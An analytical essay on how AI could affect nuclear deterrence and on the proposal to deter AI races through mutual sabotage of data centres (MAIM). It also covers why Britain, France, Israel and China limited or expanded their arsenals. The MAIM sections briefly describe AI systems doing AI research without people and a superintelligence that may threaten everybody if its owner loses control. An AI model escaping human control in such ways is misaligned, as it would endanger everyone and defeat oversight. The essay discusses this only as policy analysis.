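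### Fear of a breakthrough

A government might act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the strike could never work. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might be tempted to attack while it still had one. It might also try to sabotage the rival's AI projects, or keep its missiles ready to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack.

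Uncertainty about whether an attacker could find every submarine therefore gives the attacker a reason to hold back, but it also gives the defender a reason to prepare for the worst. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to attack.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses this idea to argue that the more confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear systems in dangerous ways. He considers software for particular tasks, such as detecting missile launches, and not AGI. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes may want a machine to respond to a warning, whereas one that trusts its submarines to survive can have people check the warning first.

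Trust in the software matters too. Horowitz expects people to trust a system too much during an early period of hype, which he considers the most dangerous. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. In 2003, American crews relied too heavily on the Patriot air-defence system's identification of targets and shot down friendly aircraft. By contrast, in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that his computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Developers also have no real nuclear attacks on which to train warning software.

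Some behaviour fits Horowitz's prediction. The United States has promised to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Russia is developing Poseidon, which is meant to work without a crew. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, as the Modern War Institute notes. (An automatic launch need not involve AI.)

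But these governments might also automate because, as Horowitz notes, dictators often distrust their own soldiers, and machines do not disobey orders or join coups. Russia and North Korea are autocracies with reasons to worry about their weaker conventional forces, so their cases can't show which explanation is right. Pakistan might be a better test, since Horowitz lists it among the nuclear powers that may feel vulnerable. He presents the claim as a prediction, and there is little evidence so far on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

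If he is right, an AI leader has a reason to leave its rivals' retaliatory forces alone. Trying to find Chinese or Russian missiles might slightly reduce American losses in a nuclear war, but it could also make such a war more likely by leading China or Russia to automate its response.

### Threats short of conquest

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race to AGI will not "rule the world." They define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They still think AGI could win its owner many smaller wars. If the United States lost the race, its nuclear weapons could protect its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country with the better AI might then fight more proxy wars because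 it expected to win them.

Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed rival. But he guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground where drones and accurate weapons can hit them. The war in Ukraine gives this guess some support.

A country with an AI lead might also take what it wants in small steps. Suppose its rival would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and the leading country makes ten demands, each worth 1. Resisting any single demand justifies a nuclear risk of only about 1 per cent, while resisting all ten together justifies 9 per cent. If the rival judges each demand on its own, it may concede all ten without ever taking the larger risk. It can avoid this by treating the first demand as the start of a series, but then it has to risk war over something small, and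 allies or voters may think it has overreacted.

The rival can't be sure when the country will stop giving way, so the tactic is risky for both. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions and cyberattacks have a very mixed record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give up things they care about. Past failures are less reassuring if AI makes such pressure far more effective, but they show that great wealth has not been enough to force such concessions.

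Countries without nuclear weapons cannot take part in the auction. An AI lead could be decisive against them, unless a nuclear-armed ally is willing to risk its own cities for them. Fearon's argument therefore gives no sufficiency point in AI for Taiwan or Ukraine. Such a country would have a stronger reason to build its own bomb, and AI might help it do so.

Keeping retaliation secure could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened governments might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone regularly tells them not to. If such measures raised the chance of an accidental nuclear launch from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would rise from about 5 to 22 per cent. A country that took them might be less safe than before, even if it still deterred every deliberate attack.

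### What would change each side's mind?

Fearon would have to reconsider if AI could continuously track quiet missile submarines while their crews tried to escape. Governments can partly test this on their own submarines. If the trackers could find every submarine for months, despite decoys and jamming, the case for a secure second strike would be much weaker. It would also be much weaker if a missile and its decoys came to cost more than the defences needed to stop them.

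Pimpale would have to reconsider if AI did most aerospace engineering but satellites and interceptors became only two or three times cheaper. It would also be evidence against his view if cheap decoys kept fooling each new tracking system. The forum essay's claim that nuclear weapons give only temporary protection would look wrong if Russia stayed far behind in AI for decades and still resisted American and Chinese pressure on its most important interests.

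Horowitz's claim would be in trouble if countries with very secure submarines automated the decision to launch while more vulnerable ones refused to.

Governments will keep much of this evidence secret, as they did with Cold War submarine tracking, so outsiders may have to judge from what governments build and where they deploy it. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A navy that started doing so would presumably have lost confidence that its submarines could stay hidden at sea.

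## The case for restraint through mutual sabotage of AI projects

A country that feared a rival's AI would endanger its missile submarines could also disable the rival's AI project before the rival finished it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could restrain AI competition much as mutual destruction restrains nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

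The argument starts with a state whose rival is approaching superintelligence. The rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage over the state if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everybody if it doesn't. Even if the rival promised to use the system peacefully, the state could do nothing if the rival later broke that promise. The state therefore has reason to disrupt the project while it still can, first through covert sabotage and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The rival can foresee this and expects to lose any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, so it does better not to start one. The same reasoning restrains the state itself.

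Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They think it could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also think states can already disrupt such a project, because it needs data centres too big and hot to bury easily, its security is usually weak, and its chips come from a fragile supply chain. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures, avoid protecting their own projects too heavily, and eventually accept inspections.

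### Acting before the event

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The main differences from a secure second strike are these:

| | Secure second strike | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's society | The rival's project |
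| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What triggers the action | Missiles in flight or nuclear explosions | A judgement about the rival's progress |
| What keeps the threat credible | Weapons that survive an attack | Rival projects that stay visible and vulnerable |

The most important difference from nuclear deterrence is that sabotage can come too late. A submarine can retaliate hours after an attack, so its government has time to check whether a warning was real. But Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a government that waits too long to sabotage a project may face a superintelligence that can block the attack. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival alone had superintelligence, and would lose 5, mostly through the risk of war, by carrying out reliable sabotage. It should then attack as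 soon as it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 5 per cent, even though most attacks at that level of suspicion would hit projects that were not about to succeed. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Protecting missiles made both superpowers safer, but under MAIM a country that protects its data centres takes away its rival's assurance that it can sabotage them. The closest nuclear parallel is the ABM Treaty, which left cities exposed to missiles. But as Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cities stayed exposed mainly because physics makes missile defence difficult. Data centres might be easier to protect than cities if a government decided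 to stop leaving them exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work without anyone identifying the attacker, since a developer that expects to lose its project has reason to halt it, no matter who would sabotage it. In their view, any race to superintelligence would bring the fear and bad intelligence that critics describe. They are right about the fear, but keeping projects exposed also makes an early attack easier.

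### Why sabotage alone may not deter

Mazarr and his colleagues doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. A country that gives up its AI project in response ends up without one, just as it would if it carried on and suffered a successful attack. By carrying on, it risks little more than the money it spends and has some chance of winning.

A small extension of the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let $s$ be the chance that sabotage stops a project, whichever country builds it, and let $P$ be any further punishment that the attack inflicts. A country that expects its rival to go ahead will then build first if the prize exceeds

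$$V = \frac{I + sP}{(1-s)\pi}.$$

As before, the cost of deployment $I$ is 1 and the chance of alignment $\pi$ is 90 per cent. Without sabotage, the threshold is about 1.1. If sabotage brings no further punishment, the threshold rises to 2.2 when sabotage works half the time and to 11 when it works nine times in ten. A government that expects lasting dominance from superintelligence may value it at far more than 11. Adding a punishment of 10 to the 90 per cent chance of failure raises the threshold to 111.

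David Abecassis makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks sabotage can probably delay a project but not guarantee its failure, since developers can restore saved work and move to other computers. To deter a determined rival, governments would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise don't risk a real war.

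Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a race. A country that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if it knows that a recursion is most likely to trigger sabotage. In the formula, protection raises $I$ and lowers $s$. If protection triples the cost to 3 but cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 50 per cent, the threshold falls from 11 to about 6.7, so racing becomes more attractive. The reply therefore works only if protection is very expensive or not very effective.

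### Would China expect to lose everything?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later restated the argument as a chain of claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have even more reason to attack.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
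|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will act, and delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the figures. It would be 39 per cent if each were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

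Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. The gap between the two countries' systems matters, not who reaches some threshold first. If American progress is too sudden, China may not notice in time, and if progress is too slow, the gap may never become large. China would have a reason and an opportunity to act if the change took months or years.

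Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence counts against this claim. If China's missiles would survive an American superintelligence, China has much less to fear from one, so a country that invests in its submarines needs sabotage less. Chinese leaders might still fear that their missiles would not survive, but Mazarr, writing in early 2026, says most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. On that evidence, Delaney's 70 per cent looks high for now, although it is a guess about what China will believe once AI is more powerful.

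### Would China attack?

A government that expects to lose its independence will take large risks to keep it. Delaney doubts that the United States could reassure China, because little would hold Washington to its promises once it had a decisive lead.

But sabotage could provoke the war that China wants to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be worse, since the United States apparently could not tell whether the long-range missiles China would use carried nuclear warheads. China might also prefer to steal the American system or copy it quickly.

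Analysts disagree about whether an attack would work. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed the biggest data centres are. Both may be right, because disabling one leading project is much easier than crippling a whole industry. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind, so even a six-month delay might have erased the American lead.

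China would also have to decide when to act. Abecassis fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Even if it takes that long, AI may take over research gradually, so no single month looks like the moment to attack. Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that this is circular, because governments would need inspections to know when a rival had crossed the line and the threat of sabotage to get the inspections.

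Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though the United States has never said exactly what would bring nuclear retaliation. Delaney adds that Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. But everyone can recognise a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace afterwards, while it is much harder to say that a rival's AI has become too good at research.

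### Would the United States back down?

In Fearon's auction, the side with more at stake can outbid the other. If China thinks its survival depends on stopping the American project, while Americans merely hope for a monopoly, the United States should back down. But if Americans expect China to race ahead as soon as they stop, they may think their own survival is at stake too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also offer to limit its own AI, which would leave Americans with less at stake.

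*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, September 2026) compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kluth writes that President Trump sees no reason to slow down and that China sees no way to do so without losing. A driver can win by making himself unable to swerve. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of this kind, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. If China had made an equally firm promise to attack, neither side could easily back down.

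Even if the threats worked, they might not be worth the danger. Delaney compares a joint slowdown with an American race, and values each future by the chance of solving alignment and by who shares in the result. Suppose someone thinks the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent in a race and 80 per cent in a slowdown, values a future shared with China at nine-tenths of one led by the United States, and values nuclear war at zero. That person should prefer MAIM as long as the chance that it ends in nuclear war is below about 31 per cent. If the chances of solving alignment are 80 and 90 per cent instead, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The case for MAIM is therefore much stronger for people who think alignment is difficult and needs more time.

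### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller asks how a country developing AI could keep its rival from attacking its projects, and groups the possible measures into three approaches.

A country can make an attack seem unlikely to succeed by protecting, hiding or duplicating its assets. Strategists call this denial. The country has to pay for most of it in advance, and the attacker can then target whatever remains weak. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks. If stopping a project is worth 1,000 times what an attempt costs, any chance of success better than one in a thousand makes the attempt worthwhile.

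A country can instead threaten to punish attackers. The United States already has the armed forces to do this, so it may be cheaper than protecting everything. But threatening only to destroy the attacker's AI project in return may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own weaker project in order to destroy the leader's. A harsher threat is harder to believe after a small attack, and it would do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay unidentified.

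Reassurance is meant to make peace look better than attacking. The two countries could share technology, let each other see more of their research, or deliberately leave their AI projects open to attack, as MAIM recommends. Mueller notes that promises to share can be as hard to believe as threats. The American government would also have to persuade private companies to leave their data centres exposed.

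These approaches conflict, since no country can fully protect its projects and also leave them vulnerable. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to build data centres in remote places and stop short of the tightest security, and advises supporters of racing to do the reverse. Weaker security would also make it easier for terrorists to steal powerful models, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent.

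Mueller thinks resilience and better ways of identifying attackers cause the least conflict, because neither gives a rival much to fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

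### A ceiling that each side has to enforce

Under MAIM, governments would sabotage their rivals' AI projects because the next system might give its owner a great advantage. More AI would still be useful to the country that had it, so MAIM would not create a sufficiency point by the definition used for nuclear weapons. It would impose a limit that lasts only while each side can stop the other from exceeding it.

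Suppose attacks keep a project idle for three months in every four, so that a year's work takes about four years. If better protection cuts the idle time to one month in four, the same work takes 16 months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this kind of problem as manageable, because governments can get better at both observing and sabotaging rival projects. But developers can improve their protection too, and the AI they already have may help. The two countries would then compete over sabotage and protection as well as AI. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

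Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments have a system they can verify. Abecassis would set the limit earlier, on advanced chips or large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily than progress in research. That would leave more time to respond, but countries would also have to give up some useful AI.

Mazarr's alternative comes closer to a sufficiency point. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies and armed forces resilient enough to absorb an AI-assisted attack and retaliate. A country that could do this would not need the better AI to be safe, just as a country with hidden submarines does not need more warheads than its rival. But Mazarr does not think resilience alone is enough, so he also wants the United States to keep investing in AI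 to avoid falling decisively behind.

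## Whether states stop when they have enough: the smaller nuclear arsenals and China

Britain has had at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since 1969. It has never owned more than about 500 nuclear warheads, although the Soviet Union had some 40,000 by 1986. France's stockpile peaked at a little over 540, and the Pentagon estimated that China's was still in the low 200s in 2020. Unlike the superpowers, these countries seem to have decided how much they needed and stopped there, so if a retaliatory force can be enough, they should be examples of it.

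They may also have stopped because they were short of money, or because the United States protected them. Three of the four countries in the table have since started to build up their arsenals or allowed themselves to.

| | Earlier stockpile | Estimate for January 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 500 in the late 1970s | about 225 | cap raised to 260 in 2021 |
| France | over 540 in the early 1990s | about 290 | increase announced in March 2026, size secret |
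| Israel | uncertain | about 90 | apparently stable |
| China | low 200s in 2020 | about 620 | growing; the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2026 figures for France, Israel and China come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda do not think Britain added any warheads in 2025.

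### Britain and the Moscow criterion

In the 1960s and 1970s, British planners came to think that a force able to destroy Moscow would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. They reasoned that the leaders of such a centralised state would not risk their capital for anything they could gain from Britain. This standard, known as the Moscow criterion, was much lower than McNamara's 150 cities. A single submarine with 16 Polaris missiles could meet it, as long as Moscow had no defences.

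By the early 1970s Moscow had 64 interceptors. Each British missile released three warheads that fell close together, so one nuclear-tipped interceptor might destroy all three. If the Soviet Union fired four interceptors at the warheads from each of 16 missiles, and each interceptor had an even chance of working, only about one missile would get its warheads through ($16 \times 0.5^4 = 1$).

Britain responded with Chevaline, a secret upgrade to the front end of the missile. Engineers removed one of the three warheads, hardened the other two against nearby nuclear explosions, and used the space for decoys. If Soviet radar saw ten identical objects from each missile, and each interceptor could destroy only one, the 64 interceptors would destroy about 32 of the 160 objects, and about 26 of the submarine's 32 warheads would arrive. Britain had restored its threat with a third fewer warheads,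 but when the government disclosed the programme in 1980, it put the cost at about £1 billion.

Britain's sufficiency point moved with Soviet defences because its governments insisted on being able to destroy Moscow, the only city with interceptors. They could have avoided the expense of Chevaline by choosing a different standard. The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, let the Soviet Union defend only one area, and it chose Moscow. In 1978 two officials, Anthony Duff and Ronald Mason, gave ministers a list of alternatives that included destroying Leningrad and about nine other cities, none of them defended. David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought the threat of about a million Soviet deaths would be enough. The old Polaris missiles could probably have met either standard.

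The limits on Trident, which replaced Polaris in the 1990s, are better evidence that Britain stopped by choice. A Trident submarine could carry up to 128 warheads, but the government limited it to 48 in 1998 and to 40 in 2010, when it also planned to cut the whole stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it abandoned that plan and raised the stockpile cap from 225 to 260. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, pointed to Russian investment in missile defence, which would mean the rise had the same motive as Chevaline. Outsiders can't check this, because the government stopped disclosing the size of its stockpile at the same time.

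Britain has also relied on American help. It draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and in a war with Russia it could hope for American nuclear support. In June 2025 it announced it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join the NATO arrangement under which allied aircraft can carry American nuclear bombs. This will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role again without requiring more British warheads. In July, when both countries were less certain of American protection, Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

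Britain now finds it hard to keep even one submarine hidden. According to Kristensen and Korda, British patrols have lengthened from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 because repairs to the other submarines have run late. A few more warheads would not speed up the repairs or shorten the patrols.

### Strict sufficiency in France

Charles de Gaulle argued that France could deter the Soviet Union without matching it, by threatening more damage than the conquest of France could be worth. On this view, a medium-sized country can deter a superpower with a fairly small force because the superpower has less to gain from conquering it. French governments call this rule strict sufficiency.

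The states with smaller arsenals have not published a damage table like McNamara's, and in practice their warhead numbers have depended on the submarines, missiles and aircraft they have to arm. In 2015 President Hollande disclosed that France had three sets of 16 submarine-launched missiles, 54 air-launched missiles and fewer than 300 warheads. France needs only three sets for its four missile submarines because one is usually under repair.

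France's ceiling of 300 warheads, which President Sarkozy set in 2008, lasted until 2 March 2026, when President Macron ordered the first increase since 1992. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he cited better enemy defences, the rise of regional powers, proliferation and possible coordination between adversaries. He denied that France was entering an arms race and said it did not need to match its rivals' arsenals. He also said France would stop publishing its warhead count.

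In *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, Astrid Chevreuil thinks France has not abandoned strict sufficiency, since it had always sized its force by what it would take to get through enemy defences. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' 2026 brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, likewise says the arsenal's size is by nature changeable but rejects any idea of parity.

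The French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, said in the Ministry for the Armed Forces' interview *Time for Strategic Clarity* that France does not size its arsenal by other countries' nuclear or conventional capabilities. That claim is harder to reconcile with the increase. In the same answer, she said France was adapting to closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China.

Both statements could be true. Suppose France wants 50 warheads to reach any country that attacks it, and half of those it fires will get through. It then needs 100 that are ready to fire. If two enemies might act together and France wants to be able to retaliate against both, it needs 200, even if neither enemy has added a warhead. The number it needs would depend on how many enemies it has and how good their defences are, but not on the size of their arsenals.

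A claim of strict sufficiency is very difficult to disprove. Better defences and new alliances could justify almost any increase, and because the numbers are secret, nobody outside the government can compare the increase with the threat.

CSIS also links the increase to France's wish to play a larger part in protecting its neighbours. The existing 290 warheads might have been enough to deter an attack on France, but its allies are used to American ideas about deterrence, in which numbers matter more. Extra warheads may reassure Poland or Germany, but they do less to answer Kissinger's old doubt about whether a government would sacrifice its own cities for an ally, since France could already destroy many Russian cities.

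### Israel's undeclared force

Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so it has published no doctrine that would show how many it thinks it needs. It probably assembled its first crude devices around the time of the 1967 war. Most outside analysts assume that it keeps the weapons as a last resort against threats to its existence.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads and think the number is stable. Israel is probably modernising its Jericho missiles, and in 2025 it stepped up construction at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, for reasons it has not disclosed.

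Israel appears to have stopped at ninety warheads, since analysts think it has made enough plutonium for considerably more. But none of its declared enemies has had nuclear weapons of its own, so Israel hasn't had to build a force that could survive a nuclear first strike from them. It has also tried to stop them from getting such weapons. It bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 it attacked Iranian nuclear sites rather than rely on its arsenal to deter a nuclear-armed Iran.

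### China's decades of restraint

China tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not deploy its first missile able to reach most of the United States, the DF-5, until 1981. For the next quarter century, it had at most about 20 of them.

Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, two American specialists on China, tried to explain this restraint in 2010. They argued that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as useful mainly for preventing nuclear attack and blackmail, and thought a few were enough for both. Political turmoil had also kept Chinese officers from working out a detailed nuclear doctrine. Fravel and Medeiros called the strategy that eventually emerged "assured retaliation".

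For a long time China's ability to retaliate was not very assured. Its DF-5 missiles sat in silos and needed fuelling before launch, and China stored the warheads separately. If an attacker aimed two accurate warheads at each of 20 silos, and one warhead in five failed, about one missile would survive. China relied on the Americans not being sure they had found every missile. Either its leaders had a very low standard for "enough", or they tolerated having less than enough because an American attack seemed unlikely.

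American intelligence repeatedly expected China to build more warheads than it did. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon estimated China had that year.

### The silos in the desert

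China's restraint ended abruptly. The Pentagon's estimate of its arsenal passed 400 warheads in the 2022 report, 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024. Since March 2020, China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5. SIPRI estimates that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

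China's new silos may not all be loaded, though. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues have found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They can account for a stockpile of over 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to these silos.

Growth has also slowed. The Pentagon's 2025 report said the stockpile had remained in the low 600s, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 that year. At 20 a year, China would have about 720 warheads at the end of 2030. To reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon still expects by 2030, it would have to add more than 75 a year.

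Longer forecasts vary even more. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Pentagon's projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 has not appeared in its reports since 2022. But Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes an American general who said in March 2025 that China would at least triple its stockpile by 2035. Tripling it would mean about 1,800 warheads.

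The size of China's arsenal depends heavily on how many warheads it puts on each missile. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that if every new silo held a missile with one warhead, China's intercontinental missiles would carry about 600 warheads. Adding 100 for regional missiles and one for each of the 72 missiles on its submarines gives roughly 770. If the desert silos instead held missiles with three warheads each, the total would be about 1,400. China is not thought to have put multiple-warhead missiles in those silos so far.

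### Why China is building

The three main explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Silos | Alert status | Where growth ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a threatened second strike | Enough to leave survivors; some may stay empty as decoys | Higher, with early warning, because silos are easy targets | When the survivors can get through American defences |
| Coercive leverage, especially over Taiwan | Mostly full, perhaps with several warheads per missile, alongside many regional weapons | Some forces ready for quick, limited strikes | Near American numbers, or when Washington seems likely to stay out of a war |
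| Prestige and bureaucratic momentum | Comparable with American and Russian numbers, whatever the threat | No clear prediction | When money, plutonium or political support runs out |

The new silos make China's force harder to destroy. Under the same assumptions as for the 20 DF-5s, an attack with 640 warheads on 320 full silos would leave about 13 missiles instead of one. If China had filled only 100 of the silos and the attacker did not know which, about four missiles would survive, but the attacker would still have to use 640 warheads. The silo fields also lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. China has refitted its submarines with longer-range missiles, which partly addresses the weakness that Glaser and Fetter described in 2016.

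Thirteen survivors out of 320 silos is still very few. Building so many silos makes more sense if China plans to launch the missiles before the attack arrives, and it does seem to be preparing to do so. According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre in three or four minutes. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile unit with five minutes' warning of an attack fired its missiles on the spot instead of trying to escape. One would therefore expect higher readiness from a country worried about its second strike, although it also increases the danger from a false alarm.

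One objection is that China didn't need the silos for this purpose. Kristensen and colleagues write that no attacker could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it hides in mountain tunnels. But the surviving missiles may not be enough if the United States can intercept them, and American plans for missile defence have grown with Golden Dome. Glaser and Fetter's calculations suggest that a Chinese planner already had good reason to worry in 2016.

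Regional weapons fit this explanation less well. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can hit Guam but not the American mainland, and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. The Pentagon says China is probably also seeking weapons with yields below ten kilotons. Such weapons would add little to a threat against American cities, but they might help China threaten American bases during a war over Taiwan.

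American officials often say that China wants nuclear parity with the United States. President Trump told his generals in September 2025 that China would be equal in five years. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence for this, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

But coercive leverage may not require parity. If China were confident that it could always retaliate, it might take greater risks over Taiwan and expect the United States to hold back, much as NATO has held back from fighting Russia in Ukraine. Until it has a secure second strike, China would therefore build much the same force whether it wanted security or leverage. The main difference would be whether it kept building afterwards.

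China's buildup shows some signs of momentum and waste. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left silos with lids that did not open properly, and satellite images later showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. Missile factories and related sites have expanded by 21 million square feet since 2020, so many people now have an interest in more orders. Prestige probably explains the missiles that China paraded through Beijing in September 2025 better than it explains the silos, which the government has barely acknowledged.

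The alert figures still suggest a force meant more for retaliation than for sudden use. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed up to 34 of its 620 warheads, whereas the United States and Russia together keep about 2,000 on high alert. In November 2025 China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is easy to make, but storing most of the warheads away from the missiles does constrain China, at least until a crisis.

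On this evidence, China's fear of losing its second-strike capability best explains the silos and the early-warning system. It doesn't explain the regional weapons, and momentum may have made the programme larger than either purpose required. Kristensen and colleagues also think China had several motives.

### What made them stop

Tight budgets explain some of the restraint, especially in Britain, but they do not explain the timing of China's buildup. China had the world's second-largest economy from 2010 and could have afforded many more missiles long before it started digging its new silo fields in 2020.

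An ally's protection explains more about the small arsenals in Europe than about China's. Britain and France could each keep a small force partly because the United States kept a huge one, and France is expanding its force now that it trusts that arrangement less. China had no dependable nuclear protector after it fell out with the Soviet Union around 1960, yet it kept a small arsenal for decades while facing two hostile superpowers.

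A changing stopping point fits the four cases better than a fixed one. Britain did not try to keep up when the Soviet stockpile grew about fivefold between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, but it spent £1 billion in response to 64 interceptors around Moscow. The stopping point also changes with politics. War seemed much less likely after the Cold War, so Britain and France roughly halved their stockpiles even though Moscow kept its interceptors.

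China could still be an exception. Its existing plutonium would probably support about 1,000 warheads, so it would need more plutonium to go far beyond that. By some estimates, two new reactors at Xiapu could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly 110 warheads if each used the same amount as in the first estimate. China says the reactors are for civilian use only. If it used them for weapons and put several warheads on each silo missile, while American defences and counterforce forces stayed much the same, a threat to its second-strike capability would no longer convincingly explain the buildup.

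## Whether races are driven by rivals or from home

China may be building new silos in response to American missile defences, but it may also be building them partly because missile manufacturers want more orders. The contrast between absolute weapons and relative advantages can explain a race only if governments build in response to each other. A government that buys missiles mainly to keep a factory open will keep buying after it has enough. Similarly, a company that builds data centres to sell software would build them even if AI had no military use.

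### Action and reaction

In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, Robert McNamara said that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's nuclear plans. He said that a build-up by one side, or even a realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction from the other, whatever either side intended. Michael Krepon quotes the passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) and considers it the best definition of the "action-reaction" idea.

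McNamara's main example was his old argument that the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy American missile defence with more missiles. Yet he announced a lighter system directed at China in the same speech, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

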